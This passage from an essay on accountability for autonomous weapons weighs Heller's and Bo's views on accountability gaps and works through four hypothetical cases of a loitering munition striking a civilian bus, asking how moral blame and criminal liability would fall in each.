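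An officer who has agreed in advance to answer for a weapon can owe the victims' families an explanation, an apology or a resignation, much as a minister may resign over a department's mistake. It is less clear that the agreement can make the officer blameworthy. People might admire or pity a soldier who volunteered to take the blame for every accident in the army, but the soldier would not have done anything wrong when a truck's brakes failed. An army could also appoint a willing junior officer to take the blame instead of holding the people who chose the weapon responsible. The moral gambit avoids that problem better than the prestigious office does, because the people who take the gambit are the ones who design or use the weapon.

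Taddeo and Blanchard's limit on lethal weapons also seems sensible, because the passengers on the bus did not agree to the gamble and stand to lose far more than the person who staked their reputation on it.

### Whether the gap is new

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that an accountability gap already exists. A soldier commits no war crime if he honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions and he did not suspect that it might. On this view, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen the gap, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

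In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies that the existing gap should not be treated as inevitable. She thinks armed forces too often call failures of their whole targeting process "mistakes". A commander can blame bad intelligence, while the analyst who estimated the casualties can say the commander wanted a low number. AI adds designers, testers and people who label training data, so even more people can blame someone else. She also doubts that anyone can compare machine errors with human ones, because armies publish few figures on human mistakes and errors often involve both people and machines.

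Heller is right that nobody deserves blame for what they could not have known, and a comparison with ordinary soldiers is a fair test of whether autonomous weapons make matters worse. But Bo's point about organisations is important, because a crew may be unable to foresee a failure that others in the same army have already predicted. Before the Patriot shootdowns, for example, Hawley had warned the US Army about the dangers of automatic mode. Asking only what the crew knew would leave out the people who ignored the warning.

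It can also put too much blame on that person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems had taken over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. She thinks courts could make the same mistake with the operators of autonomous weapons. As of May 2025, she knew of no war crimes prosecution involving such a weapon. She expects courts in these cases to ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk of unintended harm, which would bring the law closer to the moral reply about taking risks.

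### Four strikes on a bus

Suppose a user sends a loitering munition to attack military vehicles on a road, but it destroys a civilian bus and kills the passengers. The cases in the table differ in what was true of the munition and what the user knew. The treaty columns cover only whether the user is guilty of attacking civilians, and their entries are based on the assumption that "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I includes recklessness.

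| Version | What the user knew at activation | Guilty under the Rome Statute? | Guilty under Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known high failure rate | The munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in five for a tank | Only if the traffic made a mistaken strike practically certain | Probably |
| Reliable, but effects unforeseeable | Its profile fits buses that soldiers have borrowed, and nobody can find out when the buses will return to service | Probably not | Probably, if the user noticed the risk and had no justification for it |
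| Effects foreseeable, but workings opaque | There is a 1% chance that it will hit a civilian vehicle, and it should destroy ten tanks | No | No, if the risk was justified |
| Rare fault | Nothing gave cause for concern | No | No |

When the failure rate is high, the user is to blame for recklessness, and so is any superior who knew the rate and ordered the attack. All three views of what a responsible user needs lead to this conclusion. Someone who relies on tested performance would reject the munition because of its record, and the ICRC would object that the user expected civilians to trigger it. Understanding how the munition worked would not excuse the user either. Sparrow's objection is weak here because the user knew roughly what could happen and could have avoided it.

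The ICC might convict the user on a busy road and acquit the same user, with the same munition, on a quiet one. If the bus is the only civilian vehicle the munition will meet, the chance of a mistaken strike is 20%, well short of practical certainty. If 20 civilian vehicles are on the road and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Even on the busy road, defence lawyers could argue that the user was attacking tanks and that the court should judge the civilian deaths under the proportionality rule.

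If the user does not know the failure rate, blame depends on why. A user who never read the manual is negligent. If testers left the failure rate out of the manual, they are more to blame than the user, but a prosecutor at the ICC would struggle to show that they acted for the purpose of helping someone commit a war crime.

Views differ more on the reliable munition with unforeseeable effects. The munition did not fail, since the bus matched its target profile. But the user knew that buses normally carry civilians and that nobody could predict when the borrowed ones would carry them again. If a borrowed bus has a 10% chance of returning to service each hour, as in the earlier example, the chance that it has returned after three hours is about 27%. A user who saw that kind of risk and accepted it to attack a few soldiers was reckless. A user who never thought about it was negligent, which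 is enough for moral blame but not for a conviction under either treaty.

The user seems responsible for what the munition hit, because they could see in advance that nobody would be able to predict it. On Matthias's reasoning, they might not be responsible, because they could not predict it. The ICRC's account explains the user's fault better, because it treats that uncertainty as a reason not to launch. A supporter of tested reliability could find the user at fault only by counting how often the munition killed civilians instead of how often it hit matching vehicles.

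The user would have a good excuse if intelligence officers had reported, on apparently solid evidence, that the enemy had taken the buses permanently. Any blame would move to the officers if their evidence was poor. Whether the state broke the law would depend on whether a mistaken attack can breach the rules at all.

The opaque munition causes the most disagreement. Suppose testers had flown it many times on similar roads in similar weather, and the user had good reason to trust the forecast of a 1% risk. Hitting the bus was then bad luck. If stopping ten tanks justified that risk, and no safer weapon could have stopped them, the user seems no more blameworthy than a gunner whose shell lands at the edge of its known spread. If 99 other users made the same decision and hit no bus, it would be odd to call their decision right and this user's wrong.

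The user's inability to explain why the munition mistook a bus for a tank does not show that the user acted wrongly, unless a better understanding of its workings would have given the user a reason not to launch. People who think users need to understand a weapon's inner workings would object to that inability, and Sparrow's concern for the relatives supports them. The user could tell the families who decided to launch and why the risk had seemed acceptable, but not why the munition selected this bus, which is a real loss to them.

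If the bus had a roof rack covered in netting, and testers had never shown the recogniser anything similar, the 1% figure did not apply to it. A user who noticed the difference and ignored it was reckless, but a user who could not have known that netting mattered was not. In the second case, the developers may still have been negligent if a simple check would have revealed the problem. Bo warns that opacity can make it impossible for a court to test whether the developer or user could have foreseen the harm, so a guilty person might go free here because nobody can establish what went wrong.

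The user is not to blame for the rare fault. Suppose the munition follows written rules that the user understands, the road is normally empty of civilians at that hour, and a memory chip fails in flight and sends the munition after a bus several kilometres away. The user neither foresaw this nor should have. Heller's missile case is almost the same, and Sparrow would presumably count such a strike among the accidents that occur in any war. Someone else may be to blame if a technician skipped an inspection or the manufacturer knew that the chips were poor. On the moral gambit, a user who had accepted responsibility beforehand would still be responsible, but it is hard to see what they would be confessing to. The disagreement between the United States and Switzerland matters most here, because the state may be the only party the families could claim against.

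The officials who bought the munition may have had more reason than its user to expect an accident. Suppose the chip fails in this way once in 10,000 flights, and the army plans 30,000 flights. Each user faces a risk of 0.01%, but the chance that no flight will have the fault is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Officials who knew the failure rate could be almost sure that at least one munition would go astray, though not when or where. That does not make them reckless, since they may have had good reasons to accept the risk, and every army that buys missiles accepts a similar one. But they would have to defend the decision on those reasons, because they could not claim that the accident was unforeseeable.
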